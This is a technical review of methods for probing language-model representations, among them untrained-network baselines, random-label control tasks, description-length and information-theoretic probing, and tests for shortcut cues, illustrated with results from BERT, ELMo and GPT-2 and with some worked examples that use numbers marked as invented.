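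Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, randomized all the weights of BERT-base, including the embeddings. They probed the classification token's vector with the ten sentence tasks of Conneau and colleagues. These are some of the results for layer 7, with the untrained scores calculated from the differences that they report:

| Task | Trained | Untrained |
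|---|---|---|
| depth of the tree | 40.1 | 28.1 |
| phrases just below the top of the tree | 84.1 | 44.6 |
| whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 83.0 | 50.1 |
| which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 56.9 | 0.2 |
| sentence length | 83.7 | 91.4 |

For tree depth, always guessing the most common class scores 17.9. The untrained network beats that by 10.2 points and the trained network by 22.2, so pretraining adds only 12 points, a little over half of the trained network's gain. For the phrases at the top of the tree, pretraining adds 39.5 points.

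A rough calculation helps to explain the untrained scores. BERT's code draws its initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a normalization step scales the 768 numbers in each input vector to a standard deviation of about 1. Each head in BERT-base has queries and keys of 64 numbers, so:

```
variance of each number in q or k    768 × 0.02²           ≈ 0.31
standard deviation of q·k / √64      √(64 × 0.31²) / 8     ≈ 0.31
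effect on an attention weight        e^0.31                ≈ 1.36
```

In the untrained encoder, an attention weight typically differs from the average weight by no more than about a third, so every token receives nearly the same mixture, close to a plain average over the sentence. An average of word and position vectors barely changes when two words swap places, which fits the chance-level score of 50.1 on detecting swaps. It does change with the number of tokens, so a probe could recover sentence length from it, as Adi and colleagues found for averaged word vectors. An untrained LSTM behaves differently because it reads the words in order and mixes in near neighbours more strongly than distant ones.

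*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) has results that fit this explanation. It covers 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as identifying a noun's case or a verb's tense. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the scores of untrained transformers by less than one point. Average accuracy on multilingual BERT was:

| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (majority class) | 41.0 |
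| random embeddings and random layers | 67.0 |
| trained embeddings and random layers | 73.5 |
| trained embeddings only | about 80 |
| fully trained | 90.4 |

An untrained model is a useful baseline for testing how well a classifier can perform using word identity alone. The researchers decline to use one because they conclude that untrained models rely mostly on word identity. A better objection is that the baseline may be too weak, since the trained input embeddings here beat the version with random layers by more than six points. An untrained network should therefore be used alongside the input-embedding baseline rather than in place of it.

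Much of an untrained network's score depends on the probe's own training. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) uses a method that trains no probe. It hides one word from BERT, measures how much that word's vector changes when a second word is hidden too, and builds a tree from these effects. On two test sets, an untrained BERT found the correct head for only 16.9% and 10.2% of words, while the trained one did so for 58.6% and 41.7%. However, the trained BERT did not do much better than a chain in which each word's head is the next word. By this method, pretraining added a great deal, but most of it concerned simple links between nearby words.

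The pattern also holds for speech encoders. *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (2024) reports that the best layer of a French speech model scored 52 per cent on finding heads, while an untrained version averaged 35 per cent. The score fell to the untrained level in the model's last layers.

### A significance test against random networks

Each of these comparisons uses at most a few random networks, whose scores vary with the random draw. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test that accounts for this variation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of statistical tests, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

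One baseline for BERT is a copy whose weights are all random. In one experiment, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through such a copy, averaged the token vectors at each layer, and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe beat chance even though the network itself was untrained.

The test compares the real network with a family of null models, which lack whatever the researcher claims to have found. Different nulls suit different claims:

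| Null model | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| all weights random | the architecture |
| some blocks random | the embeddings and the other blocks |
| vectors randomly rotated | all distances and angles between vectors |
| partly trained network | what the network learned early |
| labels shuffled | the vectors, but not their relation to the labels |

Much like the majority-class baseline, shuffled labels test only whether there is any signal. Randomly rotating the representations is not a useful baseline for a linear probe. For probe weights w, representation h and rotation Q, (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h, so a probe with rotated weights gives exactly the same answers. Random rotation is better suited to testing claims about individual coordinates.

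The researcher draws B null models, trains a new probe on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ the real score) / (B + 1)

If the real network is no different from the null models, p is 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the number of null models, B. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to BERT-base with 100 random copies. On 1,000 sentences labeled for sentiment, probes on every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies, although the difference grew towards the later layers. On 500 sentences labeled for part of speech, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller than when compared with the majority class. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers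 lack this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

In a third experiment, linear probes predicted the coordinates of places from the vectors of Pythia-160m, a small text-generating model. The null models kept its trained embeddings but replaced the layers above them with random ones. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and passing the embeddings through the random layers reduced this to about 0.38. By the final layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the null models.

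A layer that fails the test may still have learned something, because a probe trained on a few hundred sentences can easily miss it. Comparing one trained BERT with 100 random copies also supports conclusions about that BERT only.

Testing 12 layers also raises the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, giving 0.0042, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 null models. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each null model requires fewer, because it takes one test. It also accounts for the researcher picking the highest score.

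### The missing baseline for the main auxiliary

Lin and colleagues trained probes on the input embeddings but report none on an untrained BERT. They rightly argue that any hierarchical information must come from BERT's own layers, but this does not show that pretraining produced it, since randomly initialized layers also add context.

An untrained BERT would probably fail their test. If its attention is close to an average, "can" and "will" in the same sentence receive almost the same context, and the probe can use little besides the words and their positions. Accuracy in the pretrained BERT also rose steeply over the first four layers, whereas Chi and colleagues found that their random network did about equally well at every layer. Running the test would take little compute because the null models need no pretraining.

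Suppose a researcher runs it with 20 untrained copies of BERT-base, on sentences with exactly two auxiliaries. All the numbers here are invented:

| Layer | Trained | Best untrained copy | Untrained copies at least as good | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 19% | 4 | 5/21 = 0.24 |
| 3 | 41% | 22% | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 6 | 98% | 25% | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |

The untrained copies score far below 50 per cent because their probes learned from the ambiguous training set to prefer the first auxiliary. Layer 3 beats all of them but does worse than choosing an auxiliary at random. Layer 6 beats both baselines but has the same p as layer 3, because p depends only on how many copies score at least as high. The researcher should therefore also report the differences in accuracy. Comparing best layers also gives p = 1/21, because no untrained copy comes near 98 per cent at any of the three layers.

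## Measuring how much the classifier learned by itself

An untrained baseline changes only the encoder, while a control task changes only the labels, replacing them with random ones. If a probe can learn the random labels too, its score on the real labels may come more from its own training than from any grammar in the vectors.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang construct their control task for part-of-speech tagging in four steps:

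1. List every distinct word (word type) in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, with the same probabilities as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on other sentences.

If "cat" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, it keeps that tag every time it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict the tag, so the probe has to recognize the word from its vector and memorize the label.

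Even a perfect memorizer cannot know the labels of words that were not in the training sentences. Its best strategy is to guess the most frequent tag for them. If a share u of the test words are new and a share m of those have the most frequent tag, the highest accuracy it can expect is

ceiling = (1 − u) + u·m

With invented values of 3 per cent for u and 13 per cent for m, the ceiling is 97.4 per cent.

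Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that are both accurate on the linguistic task and selective.

Finding each word's head needs a different control, because the answer is a position in the sentence and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang therefore give each word type one of three behaviours at random: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. One possible draw for "the cat will sleep" is:

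| Word | Behaviour drawn | Head in the control task | Real head |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | attach to last | sleep | cat |
| cat | attach to self | cat | sleep |
| will | attach to first | the | sleep |
| sleep | attach to self | sleep | (root) |

The results below are for the first layer of ELMo. The networks have one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic | Control | Selectivity |
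|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| part of speech | network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| heads | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| heads | network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 parameters and the network about 1.07 million. Most of the extra parameters seem to have helped only with memorizing.

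For heads, the network's 3.3-point advantage is harder to interpret, because it does better on the random behaviours than on the real heads. It may have memorized facts about words, such as that "the" usually attaches to a word to its right.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized a task like the real one, but does not prove that it memorized the real task. Because the two scores come from separately trained probes, a selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that the vectors contributed 26 points of the accuracy.

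### Making a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting their probes. Shrinking the hidden layer worked well, with 10 units enough for parts of speech and 50 for heads. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked, but only at certain strengths. With settings chosen for selectivity, the one-hidden-layer network scored 97.2 on real tags and 80.6 on random ones. This raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

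Training on fewer sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective, because real tags follow general patterns while random ones have to be learned word by word. For the probes that predicted syntactic heads, it greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech, but it helped the neural networks that predicted heads.

Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, was the most popular restriction at the time. It did not reliably make the networks more selective, and the selectivity of the part-of-speech network fell from 4.5 to 4.1. But it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and its accuracy from 89.0 to 90.4.

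The two kinds of part-of-speech probe also made different mistakes. The network was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often labelled as plural singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probe did this less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the network combined separate signs of "plural" and "name" by itself, in which case the mistake is weak evidence of how ELMo represents the word.

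Control tasks have since become common enough for reviewers to ask for them. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) added random-label controls to their study of word meaning, *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, after a reviewer requested them.

### Controls for the main auxiliary

The standard control suits the main-auxiliary task poorly. It gives "will" the same label in every sentence, but "will" is the main auxiliary in "the cat that can meow will sleep" and an embedded one in "the cat that will meow can sleep". A classifier that only memorizes one label per word cannot tell these cases apart, so a high control score would not explain a high score on the real task.

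The control score would probably be high at every layer, too. A linear classifier can usually fit random yes/no labels for up to about twice as many points as it has parameters, or about 1,500 points for a probe on BERT-base. Artificial grammars have far fewer words; the one used by McCoy and colleagues has 66. As long as the vectors preserve word identity, the probe could learn any labelling of those words. Selectivity would then be close to zero even at a layer where the probe always found the main auxiliary.

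A more useful control would test whether the probe could have memorized something that does help with the task, such as the token's position or the words next to it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) use controls based on position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which studies language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copy a vector from one reasoning step into a second run, in which the model has to answer immediately, and record whether the answer is correct. A linear probe has to predict this outcome from the copied vector.

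Vectors from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore train two control probes:

- In the origin control, all vectors at the same position get the same random label. The probe can learn this only by recovering the position.
- In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among the vectors at each position. The success rate at each position stays the same, but which vectors succeed becomes random.

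Their measure is the probability that the probe scores a random successful vector above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over 25 reasoning tasks:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The success rates of the positions alone get a probe only slightly above guessing, so most of the real score must have another source.

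The same idea would work for auxiliaries. The sixth word is the main auxiliary in "the cat that can meow will sleep" but an embedded auxiliary in "the cat that the dog can kick will sleep". A researcher could shuffle the labels "main" and "embedded" among all auxiliaries in sixth position, do the same for every other position, and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. The training set would need sentences of both kinds. In the ambiguous training set of Lin and colleagues, position almost determines the label, so shuffling within positions would leave most labels unchanged.

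Controls can also depend on neighbouring words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures selectivity at 19 points during the training of two text-generating models. For most of its 12 tasks, it uses one random label per word. For tasks about how often words occur together, it assigns a label to each pair or triple of consecutive words.

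For auxiliaries, a control of this kind would show how easily the probe can memorize word pairs such as "that can". Memorizing these pairs could help with the real task, since in Lin and colleagues' grammar an auxiliary directly after "that" is always in an embedded clause. It would not help with "the cat that the dog can kick will sleep", because "dog can" also occurs in main clauses. If the probe can learn random labels for pairs, its score on sentences of this type is the one to look at.

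### Control scores also depend on the vectors

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this claim on GPT-2, a text-generating model. They reasoned that if it were true, a probe should learn the control task's random labels equally well from any vectors, including those of a GPT-2 with random weights.

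One study compared two ordinary probes with its own method, in which GPT-2 itself predicts the label. The input is the sentence, the word in question and a prefix of 200 artificial tokens. Training changes only the prefix.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
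| two-layer network | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |

All three methods learned the random tags much better from the trained model, so a control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The two ways of checking a method also give conflicting results for prompting. Its selectivity is the lowest, at 19.8, which suggests that it learns the most by itself, but it barely beats the majority class on the random GPT-2, which suggests that it learns the least.

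Hewitt and Liang's results also show that the vectors matter, but the difference is in the opposite direction. Their linear probe scored 71.2 on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 75.7 with an untrained layer. That untrained layer received trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2, which may be why words were harder to identify in the randomized model.

Because of this objection, a control score can't be treated as a fixed property of the probe. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes, such as the linear probe and the network, on the same vectors. Comparing it across layers or models is riskier, because a difference may only mean that words are easier to identify in one of them. Hewitt and Liang compare selectivity across layers to argue that ELMo's first layer does better than its second on part of speech partly because its vectors make words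 easier to identify.

### Counting the cost of learning

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) count the bits needed to transmit the real labels instead of training on a second set. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to get one.

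The online code does this without sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the design of the probe, its random seed and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

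L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their vectors)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly double the total each time.

Here is an invented example with 800 auxiliaries, each labelled "main" or "embedded". Layers A and B are two layers of an encoder.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
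|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.1 | 40 |
| all | | | 160 | | 320 |

Suppose a probe trained on all 800 labels needs 0.05 bits per label on either layer, or 40 bits in total. The two final probes are then equally good, but B's code is twice as long because its probe needed more examples to reach 0.05 bits per label. Voita and Titov interpret the difference between the code length and the final probe's total as the number of bits needed to describe the model, here 120 for A and 280 for B.

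They also use a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p(y | h) ]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far training moved the weight distribution, and the second is the expected code length of the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits to encode, and the training procedure removes units that the probe does not need.

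Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

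Layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, and which one scored higher depended on the random seed, but the code was consistently shorter for layer 1. The variational code ranked the layers the same way. On layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, as did eight of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried. These accuracy scores are valid, because a word vector fully determines the random tag of any word seen in training, while the real tag of a word like "love" also depends on the sentence. Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong here and description length correct, since the code was always longer for the random tags. However, accuracy measures how much the probe can eventually predict,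 and code length also reflects how much it had to learn first.

Differences in code length can look larger or smaller depending on how they are expressed. For naming dependency relations, the code was 175 thousand bits long with ELMo's word vectors, 106 thousand with random layers on top and 74 thousand with trained layers. Voita and Titov report the compression ratio, which is the length of a code without any probe divided by the actual length. The ratios were 6.4, 10.5 and 15.1, so the random layers provided a little under half of the improvement over the word vectors by this measure, but 68 per cent of it in bits.

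Description-length probing replaces the choice of a probe with the choice of blocks and training procedure for the online code, or of α for the variational code. But Voita and Titov found that code lengths were more stable than accuracy across random seeds and ten probe designs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses a description-length probe.

For the main auxiliary task, the researcher would have to encode labels for sentences in which the main auxiliary is not the first one. In an ambiguous training set, where the main auxiliary always comes first, the labels would have a short code even if the probe just picked the first auxiliary.

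### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers measuring how much information the vectors contain about a property should use the best probe available, however complex it is. They reject the assumption, behind both control tasks and description length, that a probe should not learn too much by itself.

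They define the amount of information as the mutual information between the property T and the vector R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss in bits is never below it. H(T) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the information in the vectors.

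The same definition leads to a more radical conclusion. Processing cannot add information, so BERT's vectors contain at most as much information about syntax as the sentence S. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two tokens in different contexts ever get exactly the same vector, which is plausible if one ignores the limited precision of computers. The sentence can then be recovered from the vectors, so they contain at least as much information as it does:

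I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The two quantities must be equal for any encoder that keeps sentences distinct. Looking for syntax in BERT's vectors would then be pointless, because the answer is known in advance. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe reveals facts about language, such as how much context helps to determine a word's part of speech, but nothing about the encoder.

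They trained 50 deep networks for each estimate and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the uncertainty remaining after fastText that BERT removed.

| Task | H(T) | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain | Gain as share of H(T) | Gain as share of what fastText left |
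|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 4.4% | 41% |
| part of speech, Basque | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −2.0% | negative |
| dependency relation, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 12.2% | 55% |
| dependency relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 1.2% | 4% |

BERT had an advantage for part of speech in only five of the eleven languages, but for dependency relations it had one in all eleven, with the largest gain in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12 per cent more information than a simple baseline. Knowing the words already removes most of the uncertainty, which leaves little for BERT to add. In English, BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that only context could resolve. Some gains were negative, which is impossible in theory and results from training the probes on limited data.

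Pimentel and colleagues also criticize control tasks directly, arguing that a fixed label for every word removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. They therefore object that choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorize poorly, although people have to memorize a great deal to know a language. They add that the network's mistakes with names ending in "s" don't justify preferring simple probes, since the network made fewer mistakes overall.

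Their argument implies that, if every contextual embedding is unique, the layer 1 vector for "will" already identifies the whole sentence, and therefore whether "will" is the main auxiliary. The same would be true of an untrained BERT. Yet the probes of Lin and colleagues improved steeply over the first four layers. Mutual information cannot explain this improvement, because it would be at its maximum from layer 1 onwards. The information must have become easier for a linear probe to extract.

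Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract. They say that ease of extraction is hard to define and that future work should try to define it.

### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one such definition. Their example of an encrypted message makes the same point as the lion printed in hexadecimal code: the message contains as much information as the original, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

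```
H_V(Y | X)  =  lowest expected value of −log f[X](Y) for any f in V
I_V(X → Y)  =  H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)
```

H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that do not see X. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, I_V measures the information a linear probe can use. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when X is processed. Decrypting a message increases it, and the layers of an encoder can too.

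Suppose half of the auxiliaries in a dataset are main ones, so that H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe on layer 1 gives each label a probability of one half, that layer has no usable information. If the best probe on layer 6 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and layer 6 has 0.85 bits of usable information. Under Pimentel and colleagues' assumption, both layers would have the same mutual information with the label.

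Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this theory to answer the objection. They accept the proof but conclude that probes should not be used to estimate mutual information. Choosing linear probes then means making a hypothesis about how the encoder represents a property. Unlike description length, the measure does not account for how many examples the probe needs.

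Hewitt and colleagues also fix a problem with subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's. Imagine a layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is an unusual one for that word. A probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the input embeddings, because most words have their usual part of speech. Subtraction would give a negative result, even though the layer contains exactly what the input embeddings lack. Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes:

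conditional score = score of [B; h] − score of [B; 0]

Here [B; h] is the baseline vector joined to the layer's vector, and [B; 0] is the baseline joined to zeros. Comparing the two measures only what the layer adds to the baseline. With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, the second layer's contribution to predicting part of speech was 0.16 bits by subtraction and 0.20 bits by conditional probing.

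Like the subject probe of Lepori and McCoy, the linear probes of Hewitt and colleagues only add separate terms for the two vectors. Suppose a layer encoded only whether a word's part of speech is unusual for that word. An unusual part of speech would mean "noun" for a word that is usually a verb and "verb" for a word that is usually a noun, but a linear probe would have to shift its prediction in the same direction for both words.

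Researchers have since applied usable information outside probing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) does so and notes that the value for a single example can be negative when the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and Cotterell soon gave up the advice to look only for the best probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agree that maximizing accuracy reveals nothing about the encoder, but show that choosing the simplest probes also leads to absurd results. An extremely simple probe can use hardly anything except word identity, so its best input is a one-hot vector, which encodes only word identity and makes it as accessible as possible by giving each word its own coordinate.

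They therefore train many probes of different complexity and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes how good a set of vectors is across the whole range of probe complexity.

Researchers can measure a probe's complexity by how well it memorizes. They shuffle the real labels among individual tokens, train the probe on them and record its accuracy on the same training data. A control task instead gives all occurrences of a word the same label and tests the probe on new sentences. For a linear probe, researchers can also measure complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

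The part-of-speech results were a doubtful measure of syntax. FastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. The researchers attribute this to the task. A word-type lookup already labels 86 per cent of English parts of speech and 68 per cent of English dependency relations correctly.

They then switched to dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the head of every word. These are the hypervolumes with the shuffled-label measure:

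| Vectors | English | Finnish | Turkish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| random | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

BERT is now clearly ahead in English and Finnish. Marathi is the exception, and its treebank had only about 3,000 training words in the earlier study by Pimentel and colleagues.

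The main-auxiliary task also meets their requirement that a probe cannot solve the task from word identity alone, since each auxiliary occurs in both roles. The probe used by Lin and colleagues would be near the simple end of the plot. On BERT-base it could memorize about 1,500 shuffled labels, and the training set has more than 40,000 auxiliaries, so memorization is unlikely to explain its near-perfect scores in the middle layers.

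## Checking for shortcuts in the test sentences

A probe that has not memorized its labels may still rely on something other than the tree. In ordinary English, a verb and its subject tend to be close together, related in meaning and arranged in a familiar pattern. An encoder's vectors reflect these clues, so a probe can score well by using them. Control tasks cannot detect this problem, because the clues are in the vectors. The researcher has to find test sentences in which a probe that relies on the clues would get the wrong answer.

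The encoder may also depend on such clues. Graichen and colleagues note that earlier reviews list surface heuristics and sensitivity to particular words as limitations of language models.

### Neighbouring words

Lin and colleagues gave their probes one token's vector at a time so that the probes could not compare words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, object that the encoder has already mixed information about the other words into that vector. To measure how much of this information remains, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector, as Zhang and Bowman had done with recurrent networks.

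They trained seven probes per layer, one for the word itself and one for each of the three positions on either side. Each probe had a hidden layer of 64 units and was trained on 43,124 examples to predict one of 8,282 words. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer for each task.

| Word to identify | BERT-base | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| the word itself | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| next word | 62.3% | 43.7% |
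| previous word | 51.2% | 43.9% |
| two places away | 24.2% | 21.5% |
| three places away | 14.7% | 12.8% |

At layer 0 of BERT, accuracy for neighbouring words was only 6 to 12 per cent. These figures probably understate the information available to a probe, because a vector that indicates a similar word, or another form of the same word, would be almost as useful for most grammatical tasks.

Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis", that the probe learns its task only from the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that the usual baselines cannot reject it. Control tasks and random word vectors test only memorization, and the input embeddings contain no information about neighbouring words. An untrained network does mix in this information, but a trained one could outperform it just by storing the same information in a more useful form.

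Restricting the probe to few training examples did not settle the question either. If layer 6 of BERT encoded dependency relations directly, its advantage over the input embeddings should be largest when the probe has few examples to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann found instead that, with up to 1,024 examples, the probe named relations more accurately from the input embeddings than from layer 6. The probe seemed to learn easy cases such as determiners first, and "the" is easiest to recognize before BERT mixes in information from the surrounding words. The number of dimensions also affected accuracy. Joining ELMo's word vectors to a copy of themselves adds no information, yet with up to 2,048 examples the probe was more accurate with the doubled vectors than with ELMo's first layer.

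This result is compatible with Zhang and Bowman's finding that pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. Their smallest training set had about 500 sentences, far more than 1,024 words, and they compared trained networks with untrained ones.

Context alone could explain a probe's success on the main-auxiliary task. In the training sentences of Lin and colleagues, no main auxiliary has a relativizer ("that" or "who") anywhere before it, while every embedded auxiliary has one shortly before it. A linear probe could learn to lower an auxiliary's score when its vector contains traces of a preceding relativizer. Such traces would probably fade with distance, as information about the identities of neighbouring words does in the table above. The next table gives the number of words from the most recent relativizer to each auxiliary.

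| Sentence | Embedded auxiliary | Main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| the cat that can meow will sleep | 1 | 3 |
| the cat that the dog can kick will sleep | 3 | 5 |
| the cat that can kick the dog will sleep | 1 | 5 |
| the cat that can meow will eat the fish that the small brown dog can kick | 1 and 5 | 3 |

In the first three sentences, the main auxiliary is always farther from the relativizer, so a probe that picked the auxiliary with the faintest trace of it would be right. In the fourth, that probe would wrongly pick the embedded second "can". The published grammar allows adjectives, so the generalization set may already contain some sentences like the fourth, but Lin and colleagues report only one accuracy per layer. A separate score for these sentences would show whether the probe relies on this shortcut.

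A more general remedy is to use pairs of sentences in which the same words surround the auxiliary. The words "the dog can kick" occur in "the dog can kick the cat", where "can" is the main auxiliary, and in "the cat that the dog can kick will sleep", where it is embedded. The probe needs information from outside these shared words to tell the two uses apart. Adding the same adjectives before "dog" in both sentences lengthens the shared stretch, so the researcher can test whether accuracy falls as the stretch gets longer.

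### Meaning and co-occurrence

In "the chef baked the pizza", anyone who knows what the three content words mean can guess how they are connected. Word meanings don't make this possible in Chomsky's "colourless green ideas sleep furiously", though the sentence is still grammatical. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell used this separation of grammar from meaning to test probes on nonsense.

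The probes were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on sentences in which pseudowords replaced many of the real words. A pseudoword looks like English but means nothing, though its ending still marks its grammatical form, so "povicated" can replace "enjoyed" and "briticists" can replace "presentations". The correct syntax tree stays the same, so a probe that used only syntax should do equally well on the original sentences and the pseudoword versions.

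The researchers tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with two probes. With the perceptron probe, which learns to produce the right spanning tree, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT's score fell 11.8 points, from 78.9 to 67.1, so the other two must have lost about 17 points on average. All three models still beat every baseline, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than a probe that used static word vectors joined to BERT's position vectors.

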